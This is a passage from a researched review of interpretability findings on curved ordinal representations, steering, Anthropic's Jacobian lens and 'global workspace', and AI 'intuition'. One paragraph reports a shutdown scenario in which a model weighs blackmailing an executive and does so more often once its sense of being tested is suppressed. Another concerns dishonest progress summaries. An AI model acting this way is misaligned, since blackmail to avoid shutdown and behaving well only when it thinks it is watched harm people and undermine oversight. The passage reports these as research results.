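where the u's are directions and the f's are functions of z that a linear probe can read. The shape of the curve thus determines which functions later layers can read with a weighted sum. Modell applied a method that learns these functions to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. In Llama 2 7B, the release dates lay on a curve that approximately separated the decades. Adding vectors that followed the curve changed the year the model gave for a work's release.

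*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) summarises an earlier paper by Modell and colleagues, which argues that cosine similarity between vectors reflects distance along such a curve. This also helps explain why the curve bends. Positive multiples of a single vector all have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, so the vectors have to change direction for nearby years to be more similar than distant ones. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve in six dimensions is a compromise between giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction, which would waste dimensions, and placing them all along one direction, which would make them hard to tell apart.

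Some ordered quantities do not form a neat curve. Bassi and Tomar studied four kinds of task in three smaller models and found the simplest arrangement for table columns and bracket nesting depth. The bracket result is weak, because in one model the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction, and probes identified the depth of new examples only 53 to 57 per cent of the time. They found no orderly curve for the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary text, although a linear probe could partly predict the order of magnitude.

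### Steering along the curve

Adding a steering vector moves the activation vector in a straight line. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where the model has much less signal to distinguish one day from another. A path round the circle would instead pass through Tuesday and Wednesday and stay at distance 1 from the centre.

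Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average vectors for each day, month, letter or age, and another through the model's normal output probabilities. Then they steered between pairs of values and measured how far the outputs strayed from normal. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

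−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 if they are identical. The table gives the total distance from the curve of normal outputs along each route.

| Concept | Steering along the curve | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The most likely answer moved through the values in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between values that were not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any of them. The researchers also searched for activation vectors that would make the outputs change in the normal order, and the paths they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did. In a separate network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the slope, while straight-line steering produced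 a blurred car halfway along.

These are easy cases, because the answers have a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested whether the method works for something like flattery, where nobody knows what the curve should look like.

### Seven days or a continuous week

A smooth curve through seven points includes positions between the days, but those positions may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's vector slightly towards Sunday and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle encoded continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, disagree. They found that stating the hour moved Llama 3.1 8B's vector by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by a similar amount.

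The researchers also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's vector halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the vector the same distance along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model encodes the time of day mostly in dimensions outside the circle.

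Sentences that are uncertain about the day don't produce vectors in the gaps between weekdays either. For a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the sentence favoured neither day, the vector moved 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the weekdays as seven spokes, with little meaning in the spaces between them.

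Gupta and colleagues suggest that Wurgaft and colleagues got smooth results because they steered at layer 28, near the output, where few layers remained to exaggerate some differences and suppress others. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, which many more layers follow, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The weekday names themselves contribute to this pattern, and weekdays are unusually discrete, so the result may not apply to colours or dates.

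### Counterexamples to the strong hypothesis

The spokes make weekdays a less clear counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, the claim that all features are directions. The seven weekdays could be described as seven overlapping directions, like the five features that a tiny network stored as a pentagon. This description would leave out their calendar order, but that order could come from how the words occur in text, as the theory of word counts predicts for the months.

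Character counts are a stronger counterexample. No single dictionary feature represents a count of 48 characters. The model encodes that count in the relative strengths of several features, each of which responds to a wide range of counts. Treating each of the 150 average vectors as a separate direction would miss most of what matters about a count, which is its place among the others, and neighbouring directions would nearly coincide. Lee and colleagues list a more radical case, in which another type of network encodes an item's position in a sequence in concentric layers, so distance from the centre matters as well as direction.

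The weak hypothesis, that some features are directions, survives all of these cases. So does much of the mathematics behind superposition. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation vector is still a sum of features, with each feature now allowed a small set of directions instead of one:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ might be the two coordinates of a weekday, and V₁ the two directions that define its plane. They call the circles linear in that each lies in a plane, and non-linear only in that one direction is not enough to describe it. Modell likewise considers curves compatible with superposition and with a version of the linear hypothesis that requires only that linear probes can read the important properties.

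Nobody knows how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret besides the circles, and they don't know why. There may be few to find, their method may have missed some, they may have failed to recognise others, or most may need more than two dimensions.

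## What Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report and what it does automatically

A Claude model has to track how many characters are in each line to break lines in the right place, which Haiku does with a curve in six dimensions. It can also say how long a line is when asked. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses different parts of its activation vectors for these two tasks. One small part encodes concepts that the model could put into words, even if it doesn't. Some kinds of reasoning depend on this part, but fluent writing and many other routine tasks mostly do not. The method finds only concepts with one-token names, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the model.

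### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is based on how a small change to the activation vector h at one layer and one token passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vector z, both at that token and at later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian describes it. The entry in row i and column j is ∂zᵢ/∂hⱼ, the rate at which the i-th number of z changes with the j-th number of h.

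The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes up which word a direction generally leads to and what the model is using that direction for in this prompt. The researchers therefore average over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t), over all prompts, all positions t and all t′ ≥ t

In an invented example, pushing along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 100 prompts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 3, but only in the one prompt that asks about legs. The average increase is 1 for "spider" and 0.03 for "eight", so the lens links the direction to "spider".

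A language model normally gets its word scores by multiplying the last layer's vector by a table W, which has one row per token. The lens does the same with Jh:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector as the model does before its output, and softmax turns scores into probabilities using exponentials, as in the skip-gram formula. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Each token has its own row of WJ, a direction that the researchers call the token's J-lens vector.

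An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to h, as if every layer used the same code as the last one. It works in late layers but mostly gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns a conversion for each layer that predicts the model's output, so it tends to jump to the answer. For a question whose unspoken middle step is Mars and whose answer is "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". (Layer numbers here run from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

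The model has more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can reach any point in activation space. To pick out a smaller region, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few at a time. The J-space consists of all vectors of the form

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_kv_k, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

where the v's are J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. A program splits each activation vector into a sum of this kind and a remainder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the model's vocabulary supplies the dictionary. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The split isn't unique, because J-lens vectors overlap and the program picks them one after another.

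In Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, it often shows abstract concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it shows the next token.

### From spider to ant

One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that the model neither reads nor writes. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped it for "ant". If s and a are the amounts of the two J-lens vectors in h, the swap is

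h′ = h + (s − a)(v_ant − v_spider)

With s = 5 and a = 1, the new vector contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything else stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unspoken middle step changed the answer to match in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". This makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly because the "spider" vector already contained some "8".

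The same method changed a rhyme the model had planned. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model began its second line, which ended "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended "the morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

Directions chosen for their effect on words can be expected to change the model's words, so a better test starts with vectors found another way. The researchers asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of this vector's variance. They then told the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two items' vectors put the new item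 among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest of the vectors did so in 5 per cent, and in none when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the new item back into the J-space.

The researchers had scaled the two parts to equal length, which favours the J-space part because it is normally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. But in a related experiment, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength. In that experiment, they told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to name the thought. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read this message, it named lightning at the right point in its reply, and not before.

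The difference was smaller for reasoning. The researchers tested 90 two-step questions, using vectors for the middle step that they had found without the lens. Swapping the J-space part of these vectors changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space part at its normal value, so most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space in later layers.

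Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of swapping "France" for "China". This one swap changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia, so several later calculations must use the country from one shared place. The full experiment also covered months, animals and numbers, and swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. They worked best for countries (42 of 48 trials) and never worked for numbers (0 of 48). Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total number of successes to 101.

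### Naming Spanish and writing it

A Spanish passage doesn't have to state its language, but the model needs that information to continue the passage and to answer questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages with different tasks and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space each time.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
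| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages in different languages, the answers to questions like the first four changed to match the swap on nearly every trial, while the last two tasks hardly changed. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so a probe would have found it each time. But the model used it only to name the language or infer something from it.

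The researchers made the swap at the tokens of the question, so the model could still get the language from the passage itself. It may have done so when it continued in Spanish, but it didn't when it named the language. The model therefore gets the language from different places for the two kinds of task, though the experiment doesn't identify which source it uses for writing.

### The line count appears on request

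In the line-break experiment, which used 11 passages, the model did well on all three tasks: continuing a passage with lines of the same width, stating how many characters a line held, and giving the first letter of that number when spelled out.

When the model only had to continue one of these passages, it broke the line in about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the count, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. When it had to give only the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions and it answered F, for "forty-six", without writing any number. The researchers then replaced every J-lens vector for a number in the forties with the vector for the matching number in the sixties. The stated count became 65 and the letter became S, but the line break stayed where it was.

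The unchanged line break is weak evidence on its own, because swapping number words can have little effect where there are none to swap. The Spanish passages are stronger evidence, since the word was present and swapping it still didn't change the writing. The line-break experiment also shows that the same information can be outside the J-space for one task and inside it for another.

Asking the model about a property can be enough to bring that property into the J-space. In one experiment, the model read the same passage twice, once to predict the next word and once to name that word's part of speech. It correctly predicted an adjective both times, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when the task was to name the part of speech.

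Instructions can also change the J-space without changing the rest of the model's internal activity. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens's list, but a probe for Python that excluded the J-space barely responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code. With verb tense, they also found the reverse. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated the tense probe, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

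One result doesn't fit a simple split between reporting and automatic tasks. The model read a sentence that implied a country, such as one mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for "France" from layers 38 to 54, the earlier part of the range where the lens works, left the model able to name France. But when it had to name another country, it wrongly said France about five times as often as before. In these layers, only the task of avoiding the word depended on the vector. Removing the vector from layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely in both tasks.

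### Abilities that survive without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the activation vector across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any tokens that were among the model's ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that they would not simply delete the answer. The table groups the 14 tasks by how the suppression affected them.

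| Result after suppression | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even with the widest range of layers | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out |
| Score well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, with its J-space intact | Two-step questions, analogies, trivia, summaries, translation, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher |
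| Score held up much better when the model wrote out its steps | School maths problems, with written steps or with a direct answer |

The heaviest suppression cut scores on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. The maths result makes sense if the J-space holds intermediate results, because a model that writes them down can reread them in its own text. In ordinary text, suppression changed far fewer predictions, and the model stayed fluent. It tended to go wrong where the next word depended on something the text only implied, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

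The two groups of tasks also differ in the kind of answer they required. Most of the tasks the model could still do only required it to choose among given answers or copy words from a passage, while most of those it failed required it to produce an answer itself. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the surviving abilities, but the model failed at trivia, which also tests factual recall. Removing directions that lead to words might harm free writing more than multiple choice, whether or not a task needs reasoning. The researchers spared the directions for likely next tokens, but they might still have removed the direction for a word needed a little later.

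A narrower intervention avoids some of this problem. The researchers switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads in layers 38 to 92 that most faithfully copy J-lens vectors from one token to another. The model's rate of reporting a planted thought fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower it. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

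It is also unclear what "automatic" means here. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, and note that this only partly matches what people do without thinking. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is then true by definition. It becomes testable only if someone can predict which tasks will need the J-space, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet do this for most tasks.

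### Reading and training what stays unspoken

The lens can also pick up assessments that don't appear in the model's answer. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The lens shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" as the model reads about the affair. In 180 normal runs, the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar tokens, it wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explains its good behaviour.

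If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say if asked should change what it does when nobody asks. The researchers tested this by interrupting Haiku 4.5 mid-task and training it to write a short reflection on the principles that applied. They then had it summarise progress, without interruptions, from transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. A language model graded the summaries for dishonesty from 0 to 1. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, with deceptive instructions, removal undid only part of the gain and also made the untrained model worse, so the effect was less specific.

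### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues took their idea from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain conscious access in people. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly in isolation. Information becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that all the processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues compare only these functions and take no position on whether a language model has experiences.

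Some measurements of the network fit the comparison. The neurons in the next layer amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, as one would expect if many parts of the network use them. The J-space also has a limited capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but many of them stand for related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in all the layers combined, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was of animals, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read only the first few. The J-space was representing the category, and the animals disappeared from it soon after the list switched to colours.

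Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory based on neurons, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) at Anthropic's invitation. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but list differences from the brain. They expect a brain's workspace to use dedicated neurons with long connections, while the J-space shares its units with everything else the model encodes. Brain activity can sustain itself by circulating, while a forward pass goes through the layers once. They accept that successive layers, and the text a model writes and then reads, may partly make up for the lack of circulation.

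Dehaene and Naccache also consider one of the theory's main predictions not yet fully demonstrated. In people, a stimulus close to the limit of perception tends to enter awareness either fully or not at all, a switch they call ignition. To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model mixtures of the input vectors for two countries, shifting step by step from one to the other. In early layers, the activation vector moved gradually as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. But the part of the vector outside the J-space began to do nearly the same, only slightly later and less sharply. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a change at that depth than of a switch specific to the J-space.

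Dehaene and Naccache also expected two tasks to compete for space. While copying a sentence, the model held both citrus fruits and farm animals in its J-space at the same token about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and the answer to a sum rarely shared a token. The answer reached the top of the lens in 95 per cent of trials when it was the only task, and in 72 per cent when the model also had to hold a concept. This shows some competition, but Dehaene and Naccache think it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

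Their commentary also points out that a model can have access to a result without having access to how it reached that result. In earlier work by the same Anthropic group, a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used.

### Concepts without a one-word name

The lens has one vector per token, so it can miss or split concepts that take several tokens to write. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant that finds a vector for a longer word from passages in which that word would come next. Swapping Tchaikovsky's vector for Beethoven's changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which the ordinary lens could not do. But the variant sometimes gives the answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to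 choose its vocabulary in advance.

This limit makes a missing concept harder to interpret. Swaps of small numbers failed in the France-type experiment either because the model calculates with them outside the J-space or because the representation it uses for them doesn't line up with the number tokens. Even when the right words appear, a list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Some dictionary entries from a sparse autoencoder also had stronger connections to the next layer than the J-lens vectors did, which Gurnee and colleagues take to mean that the lens only approximates the representations that matter.

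Because the definition is based on verbal output, it partly guarantees that J-lens vectors affect what the model says. It is more informative that they also affect unspoken steps and have no effect on some tasks that use the same information. The lens would miss a shared representation with no link to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that people's workspaces contain images and planned movements as well as words, and that models able to generate pictures might develop a visual part.

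Anthropic makes Sonnet 4.5, chose the tasks and ran the experiments, and outsiders cannot inspect the model's activation vectors. The commentaries are not fully independent either, since Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with one of the researchers before it was finished, and some of it changed in response to their questions. Anthropic has released its code and test prompts, and anyone can try the lens on open models through the website Neuronpedia. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects the invited responses and includes a replication of some of the findings by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also worked on Othello-GPT. He used an open model, so at least those findings are not unique to Claude.

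## What researchers mean when they call these representations intuition

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage in fluent Spanish even after researchers have altered the part of its activations that it uses to name the language. People also speak their own language without thinking about its grammar, and some researchers call both abilities intuition. But the word covers several claims, some of which are theories of the human mind and others about what networks do well. Psychologists have studied when people's intuition can be trusted, and researchers can use their findings to test networks, some of which do better than others. Many newer language models write out their reasoning, so the comparison now applies mainly to what happens in a single forward pass.

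### Smolensky's intuitive processor

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes the human mind as running two kinds of program. A "conscious rule interpreter" follows instructions expressed in words, as a student does when solving a physics problem with textbook formulas. An "intuitive processor" handles perception, practised movements, fluent speech, and an expert's feel for a problem or a game. Smolensky presumes it also produces all animal behaviour.

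Rules stated in words are useful to a society because many people can read them, check each other's conclusions and apply them with little experience. An expert's knowledge is private, not completely reliable, and depends on long experience, so Smolensky sees no reason for it to take the same form.

Cognitive scientists traditionally assumed that experts also follow rules, but unconsciously. Smolensky rejected this for three reasons. Programs built on that assumption seemed too inflexible to match real experts, writing down all the rules of common sense looked impractical, and researchers had learned almost nothing from the assumption about how brains represent knowledge. He acknowledged that he was stating an alternative without arguing that it was true, and he expected a serious test to be at least a decade away.

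In Smolensky's alternative, the intuitive processor's state is an activation vector, its knowledge is in the weights, and each concept is a pattern over many units. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, for example, represents "go" as a large pattern of fine details of sound. One such detail is "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which English speakers don't consciously use. Smolensky's central hypothesis is that only a description of the units and weights can be complete and exact, while one in terms of concepts, such as "add -ed to form the past tense", can only be approximate. Smolensky (1987) compares this to the way classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*.

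Smolensky's claim is stronger than saying that the brain is a network. A network can run an ordinary program of rules, and if the brain worked that way, those rules would describe intuition completely and Smolensky would be wrong. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, favoured logic and symbols, but in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987) he thought it worth exploring whether symbols alone are insufficient, especially where intuition is important.

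### Statements by Hinton, LeCun and Bengio

Bengio and colleagues connect intuition to the way a network generalises between similar vectors, extending what it has learned about Tuesday to Thursday without a chain of reasoning. They suggest that "immediate, intuitive analogical reasoning" is people's main way of reasoning, and that step-by-step logic developed much later. In 2015, the three had already written of fast "intuitive" inference with large activity vectors. Their argument explains how a network can reason by resemblance, but applying it to people also assumes that brains represent concepts in much the same way. In their lecture, they also list tasks that people solve through deliberate, conscious steps as a future challenge for deep learning.

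Hinton drew the contrast more sharply after winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, when he said that AI based on neural networks "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning". The Nobel Foundation prints this remark in his *Banquet speech* (2024), which he gave on 10 December. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), which he gave two days earlier, but a published transcript of the lecture doesn't contain it.

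Hinton might have given evidence for the claim in a lecture, but in the speech he moves straight on to the benefits and risks of AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues also apply his remark to large language models, whereas he was speaking about neural networks in general.

### Networks as System 1

Many comparisons use terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called fast, automatic and unconscious thinking System 1, and slow, effortful and conscious thinking System 2. The computer scientist Fabrizio Falchi applies this to AlphaGo, with the networks as System 1 and the tree search as System 2. Strong chess players describe a similar division. Rosenbacke and colleagues quote the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who said he usually feels the right move immediately, and they add that he spends the rest of his time checking it. But AlphaGo's search examines far more positions than anyone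 could consciously consider, so it resembles System 2 only in working step by step.

In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) argues that large language models roughly match human intuition. Although no single sentence captures an intuition, a vast number of sentences by different people may capture many. Training on this text also resembles the repeated experience from which people develop intuition. Sun adds that both people and models settle on a likely continuation without considering every alternative, and often without planning the sentence.

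That last similarity is weaker than it sounds. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it compares all the alternatives for the next token, though not for whole sentences. Sonnet 4.5 also chose a rhyme before it began the line. Sun's better evidence comes from studies where models' answers show human biases. For example, people judge a logical argument partly by whether they believe its content, and language models do something similar. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared successes, because there are usually many ways to get the right answer. However, a model may have learned the mistakes from human writing.

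Rosenbacke and colleagues use System 1 only as a metaphor and don't claim that language models have a psychology. They also cite critics who consider the two systems an oversimplification even of human thinking. If System 1 is just a name for a loose collection of processes, comparing a network to it doesn't explain how the network works.

### Recognition, practice and rules

Psychologists have a less mysterious account of expert intuition. Herbert Simon, who worked in both psychology and AI, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Falchi quotes a similar remark by Kahneman, who saw no real difference between a doctor who recognises a disease from a patient's face and a small child who points at a dog and says "doggie". Neither the doctor nor the child can say which clues led to the answer.

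Recognition can also be wrong, and psychologists disagreed for years about whether to trust it. Gary Klein had more faith in expert intuition than Kahneman, who was sceptical, but after six years of discussion they published a joint paper in 2009. By Falchi's account, they agreed that two conditions matter most: the environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had long practice learning its regularities. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) cites the 2009 paper for the importance of feedback. Chess meets both conditions, because the rules never change and every game has a result. A doctor who never finds out what happened to patients might practise for decades without meeting the second condition.

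The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in 1986 that beginners follow rules, while experts mostly see what a situation calls for because it resembles earlier ones. They agreed with Simon about recognition but opposed his kind of AI, which tried to capture expertise as rules for manipulating symbols. Smolensky's intuitive processor offers one way to reconcile the two views, since a network can recognise a situation without storing explicit rules about it.

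### Four marks that researchers can test

These accounts suggest four marks of intuition. The table lists evidence that would help to show whether a network's judgements have each of them.

| Mark | Relevant evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Performance in one forward pass, without search or written steps | Most of the ability disappears |
| No statable steps | The network's explanation, compared with what interventions reveal | The explanation matches the process |
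| Learning from feedback | Performance before, during and after training, and with different kinds of feedback | An untrained network does equally well, or feedback makes no difference |
| Reliability only in familiar conditions | Performance on inputs unlike the training data | The network does equally well on them |

Time in milliseconds is a poor measure of whether something is fast in the way intuition is. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than a person recognises a face, but nobody calls its multiplication intuition. Taking away the slower methods and seeing how much skill remains is more informative. AlphaGo Zero and the chess networks retained a great deal of skill without tree search, although search made them much stronger. Sun doesn't require speed at all, and counts an understanding that emerges slowly as intuition, provided that explicit reasoning plays no part.

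The second mark is about what the judge can state, not what an outside observer can find out. Simon said that people have no access to the processes by which they recognise a familiar face, and Falchi believes the same is true of deep learning. But researchers can now describe some of the processes inside networks. They rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand, and Othello-GPT still predicted legal moves well after they replaced many of its neurons with short decision trees. Neither network could have given those descriptions itself. A language model can produce an explanation, but in one experiment a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used.

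Such descriptions are also the best available test of Smolensky's hypothesis for artificial networks. If researchers could replace a whole network with rules about concepts and get exactly the same behaviour, that network would be a counterexample. The Othello-GPT trees account for most of the variation in only some of the neurons. This is compatible with his view, but also with the possibility that complete rules exist and researchers have not yet found them all.

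Almost every trained network learns from some kind of feedback, so the kind matters more than whether there is any. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own games, as a chess player does. In its main training, a language model gets feedback on every token, but only about which token came next. If the text contains a false statement, training still rewards the model for predicting it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, this is good practice for judging how people write, but poorer for judging whether what they write is true.

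The fourth mark fits some networks but not others. KataGo badly misjudges large rings of stones, and a model trained on taxi routes did much worse after a few forced detours. But the Othello network trained on random games predicted the right moves on boards that no legal game can reach. Researchers have to decide which inputs count as familiar before they run the test, because otherwise they could explain any result by choosing the label afterward.

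### Objections to the word

One objection is that "intuition" groups abilities that have little in common. Smolensky assigns seeing a chair, riding a bicycle and sensing a good chess move to the intuitive processor because none of them involves consciously applying rules. These abilities may share nothing else, so a network's success at one is poor evidence that it has the others. CLIP, for example, is good at recognising objects but bad at counting them, although people can count three or four objects at a glance. Nielsen raised the same concern about AlphaGo. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by naming the ability they mean and testing for it.

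Another objection is that a forward pass can contain several steps of calculation. Leela's chess network encodes a later move before choosing the first one, and Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months by adding two numbers and converting the sum to a month. Calling such processing "intuitive" may mean only that the calculation doesn't appear in the network's output.

This shows that a judgement made in one pass can have steps, but it can still count as intuition, because the definition requires only that the judge can't state them. Human intuition may also involve many unconscious steps. The example of the months also fits part of Smolensky's picture. We can describe the method in ordinary concepts, but the network adds using neurons whose activity repeats at fixed intervals, and nobody consciously adds that way.

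People also need far fewer examples than networks do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child who learns what a Segway is from seeing one and hearing its name. Training a network, by contrast, typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds of weight changes. AlphaGo's first policy network learned from about 150,000 human games. Someone playing ten games a day would need 41 years to play that many, and more than 8,000 years to play the 30 million games that DeepMind generated to train the value network.

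Part of the reason is that labels and results carry little information. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits on average. With 1,000 categories, as in ImageNet, that is about 10 bits per picture. The result of a Go game conveys at most 1 bit. Pictures, sound and video contain far more, and people seem to learn a great deal by observing them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that this background knowledge lets people learn to drive with only a few hours of practice.

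A fair comparison would therefore include everything a person has learned before trying a new task. Networks also need fewer examples once they have learned from other data. CLIP could recognise new categories from a written label alone, though only after training on 400 million pictures with text. So the large number of examples networks need is evidence that they acquire their abilities differently from people, but not that their judgements work differently after learning.

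The comparison may also lead people to trust networks too much. A grandmaster's intuition deserves some trust because it has a long record of success and because other players have a rough idea of when it might fail. Calling a network's output intuition can suggest that it deserves the same trust. But people can't rely on their experience of human experts to predict when a network will fail. The Go program KataGo, for example, plays better than any professional but loses to a trick that amateurs can learn, and its confidence gives little warning of the loss.

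Rosenbacke and colleagues are more concerned that people can mistake fluent language for knowledge. But they use the comparison with intuition as a warning, and argue that human reasoning must check what language models produce. Falchi also uses the comparison to set limits, and suggests trusting a network only if its training set was large and represented the situations in which people will use it. It would take experiments with users to find out whether the word "intuition" makes people more or less careful.

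### Models that write out their reasoning

By 2025 and 2026, many language models were writing long passages of reasoning before they gave an answer. Each token still comes from one forward pass, but it then becomes part of the input to the next. If a model has 60 layers and writes 2,000 tokens before it answers, the whole process can have up to 120,000 layers in sequence, compared with 60 in a single pass. The model can therefore spend longer on a hard problem, store intermediate results in the text, and correct earlier mistakes.

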